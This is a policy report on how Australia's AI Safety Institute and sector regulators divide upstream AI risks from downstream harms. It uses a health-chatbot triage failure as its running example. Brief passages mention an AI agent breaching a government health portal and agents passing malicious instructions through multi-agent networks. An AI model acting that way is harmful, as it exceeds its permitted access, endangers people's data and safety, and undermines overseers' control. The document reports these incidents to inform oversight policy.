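# Central AI safety hubs in government and how they divide upstream risks from downstream harms

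## What is a government AI safety hub, and what do "upstream" and "downstream" mean?

A government AI safety hub is a central public body that gathers knowledge about artificial intelligence (AI) and advises or coordinates the departments and regulators whose work AI affects. Those departments and regulators keep their own powers, so a privacy regulator, for example, still enforces privacy law. Australia set out this arrangement in its National AI Plan of December 2025, and its hub, the AI Safety Institute, began work in 2026. The main alternative is AI-specific regulation, in which a regulator enforces legal duties that apply because a product or company involves AI. The European Union took this approach in its AI Act, adopted in 2024.

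Policy documents often sort the dangers of AI by where they arise. "Upstream" refers to building a model and "downstream" to using it. The distinction is simple for some problems but harder to apply to others, as an ordinary medical case shows.

### A patient, a clinic and a chatbot

Suppose a company trains a general language model that can answer questions on almost any subject. A second company builds a health chatbot on it, and a clinic puts the chatbot on its website so that patients can describe their symptoms before they book. A patient types "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning". The chatbot suggests sips of water, toast and rest, and the patient goes to bed. But the patient has diabetes, has skipped an insulin injection and is breathing strangely. Together with the vomiting, these are warning signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that can kill without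 urgent treatment.

The clinic is invented, but the message and the advice are close to real ones. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) describe sending a similar message to ChatGPT in July 2026. The reply quickly suggested fluids and bland food, then listed warning signs, and asked about existing medical conditions only at the end, which someone who feels ill enough may not reach.

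The parties in this story form an AI value chain, which runs from the model's developer to the user. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, separates four roles before the user: a provider that develops the model, a fine-tuner that trains it further for a special purpose, an integrator that builds it into a product, and a deployer that uses the product in its work. The clinic case has no fine-tuner, though it would if the firm had trained the model further on medical records. The provider, integrator and deployer could each have done something to help the patient.

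The developer could have changed the model's behaviour in every product that relies on it. Hua and colleagues ran four scripted cases on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, giving them only the patient's words. In 9 of the 12 pairings of case and model, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. In the vomiting case, none of the three models asked about chronic illness or regular medicines, which would have uncovered the diabetes.

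A larger test, *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It checked whether 11 models chose the right next step at 269 points in patients' accounts of their symptoms. The choices were to ask for more information, suggest self-care, recommend an ordinary appointment or send the patient for urgent care. Averaged over the four choices, the models scored between 31.2 and 50.4 out of 100. A brief instruction to be safe and action-oriented improved ten of them, with a best score of 63.4. Even then, only about a third of replies asked for more information when that was the right step. Such errors could affect many people, since 32% of American adults in a 2026 poll cited in the paper had used a chatbot for health information in the past year.

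The firm that built the chatbot also controlled the standing instructions that a model receives before a patient types anything. Hua and colleagues tested an instruction that told the model to ask the few questions most likely to change the urgency, challenge risky plans such as sleeping it off, direct the patient to the right level of care and write a summary for a clinician. Without the instruction, the models gave advice before the patient had answered any questions in 9 of 12 pairings of model and case. With it, the same models did so in none. Each pairing was run only once and the four cases were hand-picked, so the counts are a poor guide to how often real products fail. They do show that a product builder can remove a good part of the danger without changing the model. Some danger remained, since even with the instruction only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about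 illness or medicines in its first reply.

The clinic decided where to put the chatbot, whether a nurse would read the conversations, and whether to try it on real patients beforehand. Evidence for the importance of that last choice comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, in which Bean, Payne and colleagues gave ten medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and did worse than a control group that used whatever it would normally use at home. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. When two people described the same kind of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and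 the other was told to lie down in a dark room. The models date from 2024 and are well behind current ones, but the lesson about testing is less dated, because a model's high score on its own could not have revealed a failure that appeared only when people used it.

Mentioning diabetes in the first message might have changed the outcome, but the patient didn't know how important it was. Doctors take histories because patients may not know which facts matter.

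A single company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI both develops the models behind ChatGPT Health and offers the product to the public, so there is no separate firm or clinic to share the responsibility. Hua and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT Health advised waiting a day or two for evaluation in more than half of the emergency test cases. According to Pulse Today, an OpenAI spokesperson responded that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product and that the company continually updates the model.

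### The public bodies and the law around them

Several kinds of public body might take an interest in the patient. A sector regulator has legal powers over one field, such as medicines, finance, privacy or online safety. Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration, for instance, oversees AI in medical-device software, so it would oversee the clinic's chatbot if the chatbot counts as a medical device. A portfolio agency, in Australian usage, is a department or agency that answers to a minister for one policy area. AI falls within many of these areas at once. In a joint release of July 2026 from the Attorney-General's Department, ministers gave the lead on a digital duty of care to the Minister for Communications, on privacy reform to the Attorney-General, and on AI safety at work to the Minister for Employment and Workplace Relations.

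Much of the law that these bodies apply is technology-neutral, meaning it covers conduct or products whatever technology they involve. The Australian AI Safety Institute's *About us* lists privacy, consumer protection, online safety, workers' rights and anti-discrimination as areas of largely technology-neutral law. A firm that misleads customers about a health chatbot is subject to the same consumer law as one that misleads them about a thermometer. AI-specific regulation adds duties that apply only to AI. Since 2 August 2026, for example, chatbots in the European Union have had to tell users that they are dealing with a machine, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

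What a public body can do depends on its statutory powers, which are the powers an act of parliament gives it, such as demanding information or imposing a penalty. A body without the power to demand information can still ask a developer for its test results, but the developer can decline.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given time, so the group changes as new models arrive. According to Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), the Australian government's documents reserve the term for the most advanced models, those at the limit of what AI can do today. The clinic's chatbot could easily run on an older, cheaper model, and the patient would be no safer. Rules that apply only to frontier developers may therefore not cover this case at all.

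### Australia's two definitions

Australia's National AI Plan brought the terms "upstream" and "downstream" into official use there. The plan's section on risk, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, defines upstream AI risks as "the model capabilities and ways AI models and systems are built and trained" that could cause or worsen harm. By "downstream AI harms", the plan means the "real-world effects" that people may feel when someone uses an AI system.

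In the clinic case, the upstream risk is the model's tendency to give home-care advice before asking any questions. The downstream harm is the patient's night at home with ketoacidosis and any injury that follows.

The plan's definition of "upstream" covers systems as well as models. A chatbot is a system, and leaving out a safety instruction is a flaw in how it is built. On a plain reading, then, the firm's omission is also an upstream risk, even though the firm sits below the developer in the value chain. The two terms also differ in kind, since a risk is something that may happen and a harm is something that a person undergoes. One flaw in a model may injure nobody, or it may injure many people through a hundred products. Harm can also arise when the model has no fault. For example, the clinic might load its chatbot with last year's opening hours, and the chatbot might then send an urgent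 patient there when it is closed.

The division between upstream and downstream differs from the one between everyday and frontier dangers. In *AI Safety Forum*, a speech of July 2026, Australia's assistant minister for technology, Andrew Charlton, describes two "horizons" of AI safety. The near one includes questions such as whether AI in a medical device is safe for clinicians and consumers. The far one covers frontier risks, such as systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. The clinic's chatbot belongs on the near horizon, but part of what went wrong is upstream.

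Under the plan, the AI Safety Institute produces technical knowledge about upstream risks. For downstream harms, it shares information and supports a coordinated response, while portfolio agencies and regulators remain "best placed" to assess harms in their own sectors and adjust the rules.

### Advisers, coordinators and regulators

Central AI bodies differ in what they can make other people do.

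An adviser tests models and informs others. One example is Australia's institute, which Charlton says works closely with regulators "without being a regulator itself". In the clinic case, an adviser could run an experiment like the one Hua and colleagues ran, find that models from several developers behave the same way, and warn the health department and the Therapeutic Goods Administration, but it could not order anyone to fix the problem.

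A coordinator assigns work among agencies and tracks whether they do it. It might decide which agency leads on health chatbots and when that agency must report, which doesn't require a laboratory. The nearest Australian example is the Office of AI, which the government created within the prime minister's department on 15 July 2026. In a speech that day, *AI in Australia's interests*, the prime minister called the response until then "issue-by-issue, sector by sector" (Albanese, 2026). The office's brief is fairly narrow. *Office of AI*, from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, describes its task as coordinating the design of new standards, with requirements on energy and water for large data centres and copyright protection for creators, which has little to do with harms such as a dangerous answer from a clinic's chatbot.

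A regulator can compel a developer to act, whereas the developer can ignore an adviser's warning. The EU's AI Office gained enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's note, the office can request documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

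The AI Office combines all of these functions. The European Commission's *European AI Office* describes an organisation of more than 125 staff that develops tools for evaluating models, helps keep national authorities consistent with one another, and investigates and sanctions model providers. The office does not cover the whole value chain, however. For the duty to tell users that they are talking to a machine, it handles products from the same company as the underlying model and products within very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most other products. If the clinic were in Europe, a national authority would therefore normally oversee its chatbot's compliance with that duty, while the AI Office would oversee the underlying model. The firm in the middle could report the developer to the AI Office through a dedicated channel if it suspected a breach of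 the rules.

### Two questions of design

Any government that sets up a hub has to decide whether advice and existing law are enough. Australia decided in December 2025 that they were. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, called this a "major reversal" because the government had dropped the idea of mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. Charlton defends the decision on the grounds that regulators who already know their sectors can apply rules sooner than a new body could. Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethicist quoted in University of Sydney's *Australia's National AI Plan released* (2025), said relying on existing law was "like trying to regulate drones with road rules" and thought it badly timed because AI is moving from chatbots to agents that act in the world.

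The clinic case partly supports both sides. Existing law already covers much of the conduct of firms that sell health products and clinics that use them. It applies less readily to the developer, who may be overseas and may never have offered the model as a medical product. In November 2026, after an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal, the Australian government announced a regulator with financial penalties for frontier AI companies. That changes its position on those companies but leaves the question open for everyone else in the chain.

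The other decision is who should answer for which risks. Teichmann proposes four principles for dividing duties: control over the system, ability to foresee the harm, benefit from the product, and capability to act. These principles give clear answers at the ends of the chain, where only the developer controls the model's training and only the clinic controls whether a nurse reads the conversations. In the middle, they point to more than one party. The developer can foresee that its model will sometimes advise too early, but it does not know which products will expose sick people to that advice. The firm does know this and can change the instructions in an afternoon, but it cannot retrain the model when the instructions fall short. A government that sends model risks to its hub and patient harms to its health regulator still has to decide which of them should review the firm's instructions.

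## How does Australia's AI Safety Institute work as an adviser?

Australia's AI Safety Institute is a branch of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Its head, Kate Conroy, is a general manager, one rank below the head of a division. Two ministerial briefs, later released by the department under freedom of information law, describe the institute's design. The first, the department's *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2025), is dated 24 November 2025, the day before ministers announced the institute. The second, from February 2026, describes a branch with three functions and funding of A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, then A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30.

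One of the institute's jobs is to monitor AI by following what new systems can do, what harm they cause in practice and how other institutions try to limit that harm. This includes technical tests of advanced systems. The institute is also meant to share what it learns with agencies and regulators, track what they do about it, and influence how people develop and govern advanced AI in Australia and abroad.

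Four teams do this work. The Emerging AI Risks team watches for new developments, and the Technical AI Safety Evaluation team tests systems. The AI Risk Advisory team writes advice for agencies and deals with outside experts and the intelligence community. The AI Regulatory Engagement team handles requests and information that pass between the institute and the rest of government. The institute doesn't divide its teams by the National AI Plan's distinction between upstream risks and downstream harms, since the Emerging AI Risks team tracks both.

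### How a finding reaches a regulator

The briefs describe each team's job without giving an example, but the clinic's chatbot can serve as one. The Emerging AI Risks team could read the research on how general models answer sick people, and the evaluation team could repeat the experiments on more models. But the evaluation team's remit is advanced AI, so it might never test the model the clinic uses.

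The Regulatory Engagement team then decides how urgent the finding is and who should have it. The Therapeutic Goods Administration needs it if health chatbots count as medical devices, and the consumer regulator needs it if firms have told customers that their chatbots are safe. The health department may also want it for hospitals, so one finding could easily go to all three.

The Risk Advisory team advises the regulator, which then makes its own decision. For example, the team might recommend that health chatbots have a standing instruction to ask about illnesses and medicines, because a similar instruction removed much of the danger in the experiments. The regulator could then open an investigation, publish guidance, or conclude that other problems matter more.

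After that, the Regulatory Engagement team tracks what the regulator does. In the February brief, the department wrote that the institute would "help ensure no risks or harms are overlooked". The institute can follow the work as a coordinator would, but it cannot assign it. If the Therapeutic Goods Administration ignored the advice, the institute could ask again or tell its own minister, the industry minister. That minister does not run the health portfolio and would have to persuade the colleague who does.

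The National AI Centre, which sits in the same department and helps businesses adopt AI, turns the institute's findings into guidance for firms and the public. The department chose the centre because it already has the contacts and channels. The institute offers no advisory service to the public, so a clinic manager who wonders whether a chatbot is safe would look to the centre.

### How a regulator reports a gap

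The National AI Plan, written by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, says that existing regulators will in turn "report any gaps in laws" to the institute.

Suppose the Therapeutic Goods Administration examines the clinic's chatbot and decides it can act against the firm that built it but not against the developer of the underlying model, which never offered the model for medical use. The regulator reports this gap to the Regulatory Engagement team, which also follows legal developments in Australia and overseas, so it can check whether another country has already dealt with the same problem. The evaluation team can measure how much of the danger comes from the model, and therefore how much the gap matters.

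The institute may also have heard from a financial regulator with a similar problem, which can act against a firm that sells an investment chatbot but not against the developer of its model. Neither regulator would see the pattern alone, which is probably the best argument for sending such reports to one place.

*Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* (Ayres and Charlton, November 2025) gives the institute the task of advising where legislation might need updating, but the plan leaves the changes to portfolio agencies. Tim Ayres is the minister for industry and innovation, so a health regulator's report of a gap in health law would go to the industry department and then back to the health department. This extra step adds little beyond the test results when a problem falls within one sector, since the regulator could have gone to the health department directly. It is useful for problems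 that cross sectors, but a portfolio must then take charge of the reform, and the institute cannot choose which one.

A regulator may also have the legal powers it needs but lack the skill to use them. The plan's sentence on reporting mentions only gaps in laws, but at a press conference on the day of the announcement, Ayres (2025, *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*) said the institute would also advise on "capability gaps that may emerge within government". For example, the Therapeutic Goods Administration might have clear authority over the chatbot but no staff who can test a language model. The institute can help with that quickly because no law has to change first.

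### Did ministers promise more than an adviser?

Ayres and Charlton caused some confusion in the November announcement when they wrote that the government would ensure the institute "has capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law".

Reporters and unions took this as a promise that the institute would police companies. AAP's *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards* (2025) described a single organisation that would advise on changes to the law and ensure businesses did not break it, and a photo caption called it a "national watchdog". A union statement carried in techpartner.news' *AI Safety Institute to ensure AI company compliance* welcomed a commitment to give the institute "the capability to hold developers accountable".

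The National AI Plan, which the government scheduled for release a week later, used almost the same phrase but, as worded, gave the task of securing compliance to regulators. In it, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote that the institute would "support existing regulators with independent advice" to ensure that companies comply. The department was more explicit in its February brief, writing that the institute "is not a compliance or enforcement body" and "has no statutory powers".

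The announcement more likely described an advisory role loosely than the government shrank the institute's role between November and February. The department cleared the first brief the day before the announcement, and in it gave the institute the objective of "monitoring, testing, and facilitating information sharing". The evidence is incomplete because the department blacked out parts of that brief before releasing it.

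The November sentence is accurate on one reading. A regulator that suspects a company of misleading customers about its chatbot needs someone to test the chatbot and explain the results, much as a court needs an expert witness. An institute that does this helps to ensure compliance. But the regulator's powers limit how much the institute can help. If no regulator has authority over the developer of the clinic's model, the institute has nobody to support, however good its evidence is.

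The institute is part of a government department, although the plan calls it "independent". The department's official aim is to "support economic growth, productivity and job creation", according to the Senate Economics Legislation Committee's *Proof Committee Hansard* (2026). Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget* reports that Ayres told a Senate hearing on 2 June 2026 he had no doubts about the department's ability to give "frank and fearless advice". He also pointed out that the British and Canadian institutes sit inside departments too. The institute has no legal separation from the minister, so its independence depends on the habits of the public service.

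### How the institute gets access to models

The institute can test a model that is already on sale, like any other customer. Closer examination usually requires the developer's consent. Only the developer can provide a model before release, switch off its safeguards so that testers can see what it can do without them, or share the results of internal tests.

Australia's AI Safety Institute gets some of this cooperation through memorandums of understanding with frontier AI laboratories that it does not name. These normally record what both sides intend to do and are not enforceable contracts. A laboratory might sign one because outside testers find faults it has missed, or because it wants good relations with a government. It can stop cooperating if the tests become expensive or embarrassing.

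Australia also gets help from other governments. Charlton signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes in May 2026. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources says the British agreement aims to share information on new capabilities and good testing practice, conduct joint research, and support the international network of such institutes. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* also mentions possible staff exchanges. With these agreements, Australia doesn't have to invent its own methods. The aims the department lists don't include access to the models themselves, so Australia may still have to ask each laboratory separately.

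The network, called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also runs joint tests. According to Australia's AI Safety Institute, Australia has contributed to exercises on how countries test foundation models, how AI performs in different languages, and the risks from AI agents, including data leaks, fraud and cyber threats. Agents are systems that plan and take actions with little supervision. The language exercise is relevant to cases like the clinic's, because a chatbot that asks good questions in English may do worse in Vietnamese or Arabic, and a regulator in Canberra would have trouble finding that out alone. In Australia, the institute works with the national science agency, CSIRO, and with the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles signals intelligence and cyber security.

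The institute cannot require a developer to provide a model before release, disclose its own safety tests or report an incident. In his July 2026 speech, Charlton described the institute as "already inside the engine rooms of frontier AI" and compared unaligned AI in critical infrastructure to aircraft flying without a certificate of airworthiness. Unlike an aviation authority, which can ground an aircraft, the institute cannot delay a model's release if it finds something alarming.

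After the health portal breach of June 2026, which became public only in September, a bipartisan parliamentary committee recommended that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, as Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reported in October. The committee also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. Voluntary agreements had guaranteed neither independent experts nor early access. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the inquiry that the company would support compulsory reporting of similar incidents, which the institute has no power to impose.

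### What the institute has produced

The institute opened a little behind its first timetable. In November 2025, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources planned to have in-house testing of frontier AI running by 30 April 2026. When the British agreement came in May, the department still described the institute as "currently being established". By July, Charlton was reporting that the institute was testing frontier models with technical partners and had begun this testing within its first month of operation. He didn't name the models or give any results. Testing with partners is also a less demanding standard than the in-house capability the department had planned, although the institute does have its own technical specialists.

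Two research projects were under way by then. The institute is developing a framework with the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, for the risks that arise when many AI agents interact. One agent may pass a false statement or a malicious instruction to the next, and it can spread through a network that no single company can see in full, even if every company has followed the rules. Sector regulators usually begin by asking which firm did something wrong, so these cases are awkward for them and a sensible subject for a central body.

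CSIRO leads the other project, which studies how people can oversee AI systems and check their work as the systems become more capable. The institute and British partners support the project. Charlton expected results later in 2026.

The advisory work has produced much less public evidence of results. Charlton gave no example of a regulator that had changed a rule or opened an investigation because of something the institute found. This is not surprising, since the institute opened recently and advice between public bodies often stays private even when it works. But the sequence described above, from detection to tracking, is still only a plan, with no public case to show how well it works.

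Charlton also said that Paul Salmon, a professor who specialises in safety science, would start in July as research lead, and that other staff had come from the UK AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind. Charlton did not say how many staff the institute had. A month earlier, Ayres had told the Senate that the institute was still recruiting, according to Dudley-Nicholson.

### Is the budget large enough?

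The institute's $29.8 million over four years averages about $7.5 million a year, but the first year's share is smaller. Dudley-Nicholson, who puts the total at $29.9 million, reports that $3.5 million was for 2025–26, when the institute was open for only a few months. That leaves about $8.8 million a year for the next three years, after which the budget drops to $7.9 million.

Assuming each employee costs $250,000 a year with overheads, which is plausible for technical staff, $8.8 million would pay for about 35 people, or eight or nine per team. That would leave nothing for computing, travel or research contracts. The real headcount is probably lower, since testing frontier models takes a lot of computing.

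Good Ancestors, an Australian policy and research charity, polled 139 professionals with expertise in AI safety and policy in late 2025. According to Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026), more than half said that funding below $10 million a year would stop them from taking a job at the institute. If the remaining money is split evenly across the years, the institute's budget is below $10 million in every year. The blog Failure First reports that 77% of respondents recommended at least $25 million a year and that over half suggested more than $50 million.

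The respondents' view of the right budget is weak evidence, because they work in the field that a larger budget would pay for and the charity did not draw them at random from the public. Their answers about their own careers deserve more weight, because they are the people the institute has to recruit. Stated intentions are still an imperfect guide, and the institute did attract staff from two of the best-known employers in the field. Money was also not the most common objection. Ninety per cent said an overly bureaucratic culture would be a deal-breaker, which is a problem for a branch of a government department at any level of funding.

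The survey also asked what the institute should work on. Cyber Daily reports that 58.2% of respondents wanted it to cover both catastrophic frontier risks and broader harms such as privacy and bias, 30.6% preferred catastrophic risks alone, and 11.2% preferred only the broader harms. The government also chose to cover both. *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026) reports that Conroy told the AI Safety Forum in July that the institute would take on immediate harms, especially to marginalised people, as well as frontier risks. But most of the respondents who wanted a broad remit presumably had a bigger institute in mind, since most respondents thought $25 million was the minimum and the government provided less than a third of that.

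Australia's institute has a somewhat smaller annual budget than Canada's and Singapore's, and a far smaller one than Britain's, which Charlton calls the global leader. Canada's has $50 million over five years, or $10 million a year, and Weatherall puts Singapore's at about $11 million a year. Britain's has about $120 million a year, according to Dudley-Nicholson, some 16 times Australia's average. All four budgets are tiny next to the industry's. Weatherall notes that OpenAI alone spent US$19 billion on research and development in 2025.

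Some politicians wanted much more funding for the institute. In April 2026, the member of parliament Chaney argued for $100 million a year and compared that with a federal budget of $735 billion (*Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, 2026). At the June hearing, Senator David Pocock asked why the institute had so little compared with its British and Canadian counterparts. Ayres, who had said in November that it would be "funded to do its job properly", now called the money a "substantial investment" and said the capability "will evolve over time".

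His answer is somewhat persuasive. An institute that can borrow British test methods doesn't need a budget as large as the British institute's, and much of what it needs to know about frontier models will be the same in both countries. It can read other institutes' results, repeat the most important tests and join international exercises at moderate cost.

The institute will find it harder to rely on foreign institutes for the rest of its remit. None of them will help the Therapeutic Goods Administration decide what to do about a health chatbot, or check six months later whether the regulator acted. Under the plan, any of Australia's sector regulators may send the institute questions and gap reports. If the Regulatory Engagement team has eight people, each may have to cover a whole sector while also following new law in Australia and overseas. The budget is therefore probably tightest for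 advisory work, the part of the design Australia relies on most. Ayres expects the institute to grow "stronger and better over time", but the funding in the February brief falls in its fifth year.

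## Who deals with downstream harms, and where do gaps appear?

Under the National AI Plan, sector regulators and portfolio agencies deal with the harm that people suffer when they use AI, and the institute advises them. One reason is that the danger depends on the setting. *Online Safety Act Review* (2024), the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' submission to a review of online safety law, compares a customer-service chatbot, which might pose little risk, with a health chatbot, whose mistakes could be serious, even though both could run on the same model. A medicines regulator knows which symptoms need urgent care, which someone who tests models may not know.

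Existing regulators also have legal powers and receive complaints from the public. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, received more than 2,000 complaints about sexual extortion in the second half of 2025, according to AdNews' *eSafety Commissioner* (2026). In these complaints, men aged 18 to 24 were the most affected, and Instagram and WhatsApp came up most often. A new AI regulator would take years to gather similar information.

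But people complain only about harm they notice. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources pointed out in 2024 that people may not know they are dealing with AI, and so may never seek redress. The patient in the clinic case, for example, might blame the food. The department also wrote that many Australian laws mainly offer redress after the harm, which may be too late when a system causes harm quickly and on a large scale. Eighteen months later, in the plan, it called Australia's existing legal frameworks "robust" and made them the foundation of its approach. How robust they are varies a lot from one field to another.

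### Chatbots and sexual deepfakes

The eSafety Commissioner enforces the Online Safety Act 2021 and industry codes. The Act's complaint schemes cover cyberbullying, serious abuse of adults, intimate images shared without consent, and illegal or restricted material. The commissioner can order services to remove material covered by these schemes.

These powers have had some effect on "nudify" services, which use AI to turn ordinary photos of people into fake nudes. After enforcement action, eight of the most widely used services withdrew from Australia or brought in age restrictions and stricter standards, according to The Queenslander's *Watchdog warns kids at risk from surging AI deepfakes* (2026). The commissioner has also helped set up a reporting system in schools, where teenage boys have made sexual deepfakes of girls from public photos.

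Other deepfakes are harder for the commissioner to deal with. The commissioner's office told a parliamentary inquiry that a face swap, fake dance video or cruel meme can cause deep distress, but that the office may be unable to seek removal unless the material meets the threshold of a complaint scheme. A more basic weakness of the older law was that it concentrated on removing material that already existed. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026) records that an independent review found this approach no longer sufficient and recommended making services prevent foreseeable harm.

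Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care on 25 November 2026. The Department of Infrastructure's *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026), a paper from the proposal stage, explains how the duty was meant to work. A service would assess the risk of serious harm to its users at least once a year and whenever it made a significant change. It would then put safeguards in place, check whether they worked and improve them if they didn't. The department proposed letting the commissioner demand information, make a service pay for an independent audit, order it to fix problems and ask a court for penalties.

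The services the paper covers include many chatbots and image generators, along with app stores, search engines, hosting companies and device makers. The provider of an image generator, for example, would have to take measures to stop users from making nude pictures of people without their consent. The lack of such a safeguard is an upstream risk under the National AI Plan's definitions, so the new law gives a sector regulator a say over upstream risks as well as downstream harms.

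In October, the lower house adopted an amendment covering chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence in place of human relationships. Services will have to protect children from these chatbots, but children may still use other chatbots, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*. Kate Chaney, the independent member who had wanted a much larger budget for the institute, proposed the amendment.

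The Greens, whose votes the government needed in the Senate, secured a right for individuals and groups to sue services that breach the duty. *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (Stan, 2026) reports that the maximum penalty also rose, from A$109 million alone to either that amount or up to 5% of global revenue. Tina Popa, a law lecturer quoted in *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026), said the original framework had aimed to prevent harm but gave people no dedicated right to compensation when prevention failed.

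That right may be hard to use. In its May paper, the Department of Infrastructure said that services would be liable only for failing to take reasonable steps to maintain effective systems, not for individual instances of harmful content. If courts read the final law the same way, someone who sues over one dangerous chatbot reply will have to show that the company's safeguards were inadequate, and the company will hold most of the evidence.

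The duty also fits the clinic case poorly. The harms in the May paper are mainly illegal material, serious threats to public safety, and content that is harmful to young people. Bad medical advice to an adult isn't obviously any of these. However, Mallesons' *Digital duty of care*, a law firm's note on the September draft, points out that a provider's risk assessment had to cover "all reasonably foreseeable risks", not only those within the duty. On that wording, the chatbot firm might have to record the danger of giving home-care advice too early, but not have to fix it.

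### AI in medical software

The Therapeutic Goods Administration is better placed to help the patient. Software counts as a medical device in Australia if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating an illness. The maker or importer normally has to enter a device on a national register before supplying it, and must hold evidence that it is safe and performs as intended. The regulator can cancel an entry, require a recall and seek penalties. It can therefore act before anyone is hurt, which regulators cannot do under much of the law that the industry department criticised in 2024.

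The regulator has applied this test to AI without a separate AI law. For example, an AI scribe that only writes up a consultation is normally not a device, but one that also suggests a diagnosis can be. In 2025 the regulator completed a review of how to clarify and strengthen the rules for medical software, including AI. When the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the plan in December 2025, it described the health department's wider review of AI in healthcare law as still under way.

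The weak point is the word "intends". If the firm behind the clinic's chatbot advertises it as a symptom checker, the regulator has a strong case that it is a device. If the firm calls it a booking assistant that can chat about health, the case is weaker, even though the patient types the same message and gets the same reply. A company's marketing claims and instructions are evidence of its intention, so a disclaimer alone may not keep the chatbot from counting as a device. Still, the test focuses on the purpose a company states, even though harm to patients depends on how they actually use the product.

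The regulator normally has no direct authority over the developer of the underlying model, because the developer makes no medical claim. The regulator can require the chatbot firm to prove that its product is safe, and the firm can pass that demand on to the developer. Whether the developer cooperates depends on how much it values the firm's business.

### AI in finance

A firm that offers financial services generally needs a licence from the Australian Securities and Investments Commission. A licensee must act efficiently, honestly and fairly, whether a person or a program makes the decision. The commission can demand documents, go to court or cancel the licence. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority supervises the financial soundness of banks, insurers and pension funds. Since July 2025, its standard on operational risk has required them to manage the risks from important outside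 suppliers, which can include AI developers.

The commission studied AI directly in its October 2024 report, *Beware the gap*. It asked 23 licensees in banking, credit, insurance and financial advice how they were using AI as of December 2023, then met 12 of them. The firms reported 624 uses, either in operation or in development. Of these, 57% were less than two years old or still in development, and 61% of the firms planned to use more AI over the next year. Nearly half of the firms had no policy that considered fairness to consumers or bias, and even more had no policy on telling customers about AI.

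The commission worried that firms were adopting AI faster than they were learning to govern it. The figures date from before firms could hand long tasks to AI agents, and 23 firms cannot represent every licensee. They are useful mainly as an example of what a sector regulator can do, since the commission could investigate a firm that gave a bad answer.

The follow-up was fairly modest by the government's own account. The plan's list of actions, published 14 months later, includes AI guidance from both financial regulators, with standards for operational risk and governance, but no new AI law for finance. The Queenslander reported in October 2026 that the securities commission would also give evidence to the parliamentary inquiry.

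Suppose a bank buys a model that turns down too many loan applicants from one suburb. The commission can act against the bank, even if the bank blames its supplier. But the bank may be unable to explain the refusals or correct the model. The supplier may hold no licence and is largely beyond the reach of both regulators. If ten banks use the same model, the regulators may have to pursue the same fault separately at each bank.

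### Consumer products

The Australian Consumer Law covers some of the gaps between these sectors. It bans businesses from misleading customers, and it requires goods to be of acceptable quality and services to be provided with due care and skill. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission enforces it together with state and territory agencies. The maximum penalties in the commission's cases recently rose to $100 million, according to the Department of Infrastructure.

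Treasury reviewed whether this law works for AI. It found that Australians have the same strong protections, including on safety, for AI products and services as for traditional ones, and it identified only minor ways to clarify the rules. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote that the government would consult the states and territories on these changes and make them "when appropriate".

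Treasury's conclusion is reasonable, but equal legal protection is less useful when a fault is harder to prove. A chatbot's fault is harder to show a court than a broken kettle because the chatbot may give a different answer each time, and its developer may have changed the model since the injury.

Some practices may also harm consumers without breaking the existing rules. With surveillance pricing, a shop uses what it knows about a customer to set that customer's price. If the shop makes no false claim, it may not be deceiving anyone. In agentic commerce, an AI agent shops on a person's behalf, and it may be unclear who should pay when the agent orders the wrong thing. The plan described the necessary changes as minor. Seven months later, ministers put both practices on a list of consumer risks to examine.

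### Three kinds of gap

A regulatory gap exists when no law covers a harm, or when no regulator has the power or the skill to address it. The four cases include all three kinds of gap, and an adviser such as the institute can help with some kinds far more than others.

Some harms have no adequate law against them. Distressing but non-sexual deepfakes are one example, and surveillance pricing is another if no existing rule turns out to forbid it. The institute can measure how common such harms are and recommend changes to the law, but only parliament can make them. Parliament doesn't need to wait for the institute. The independent review that led to the duty of care began in 2024, well before the institute existed, and the rule on emotionally intimate chatbots came from a single member's amendment.

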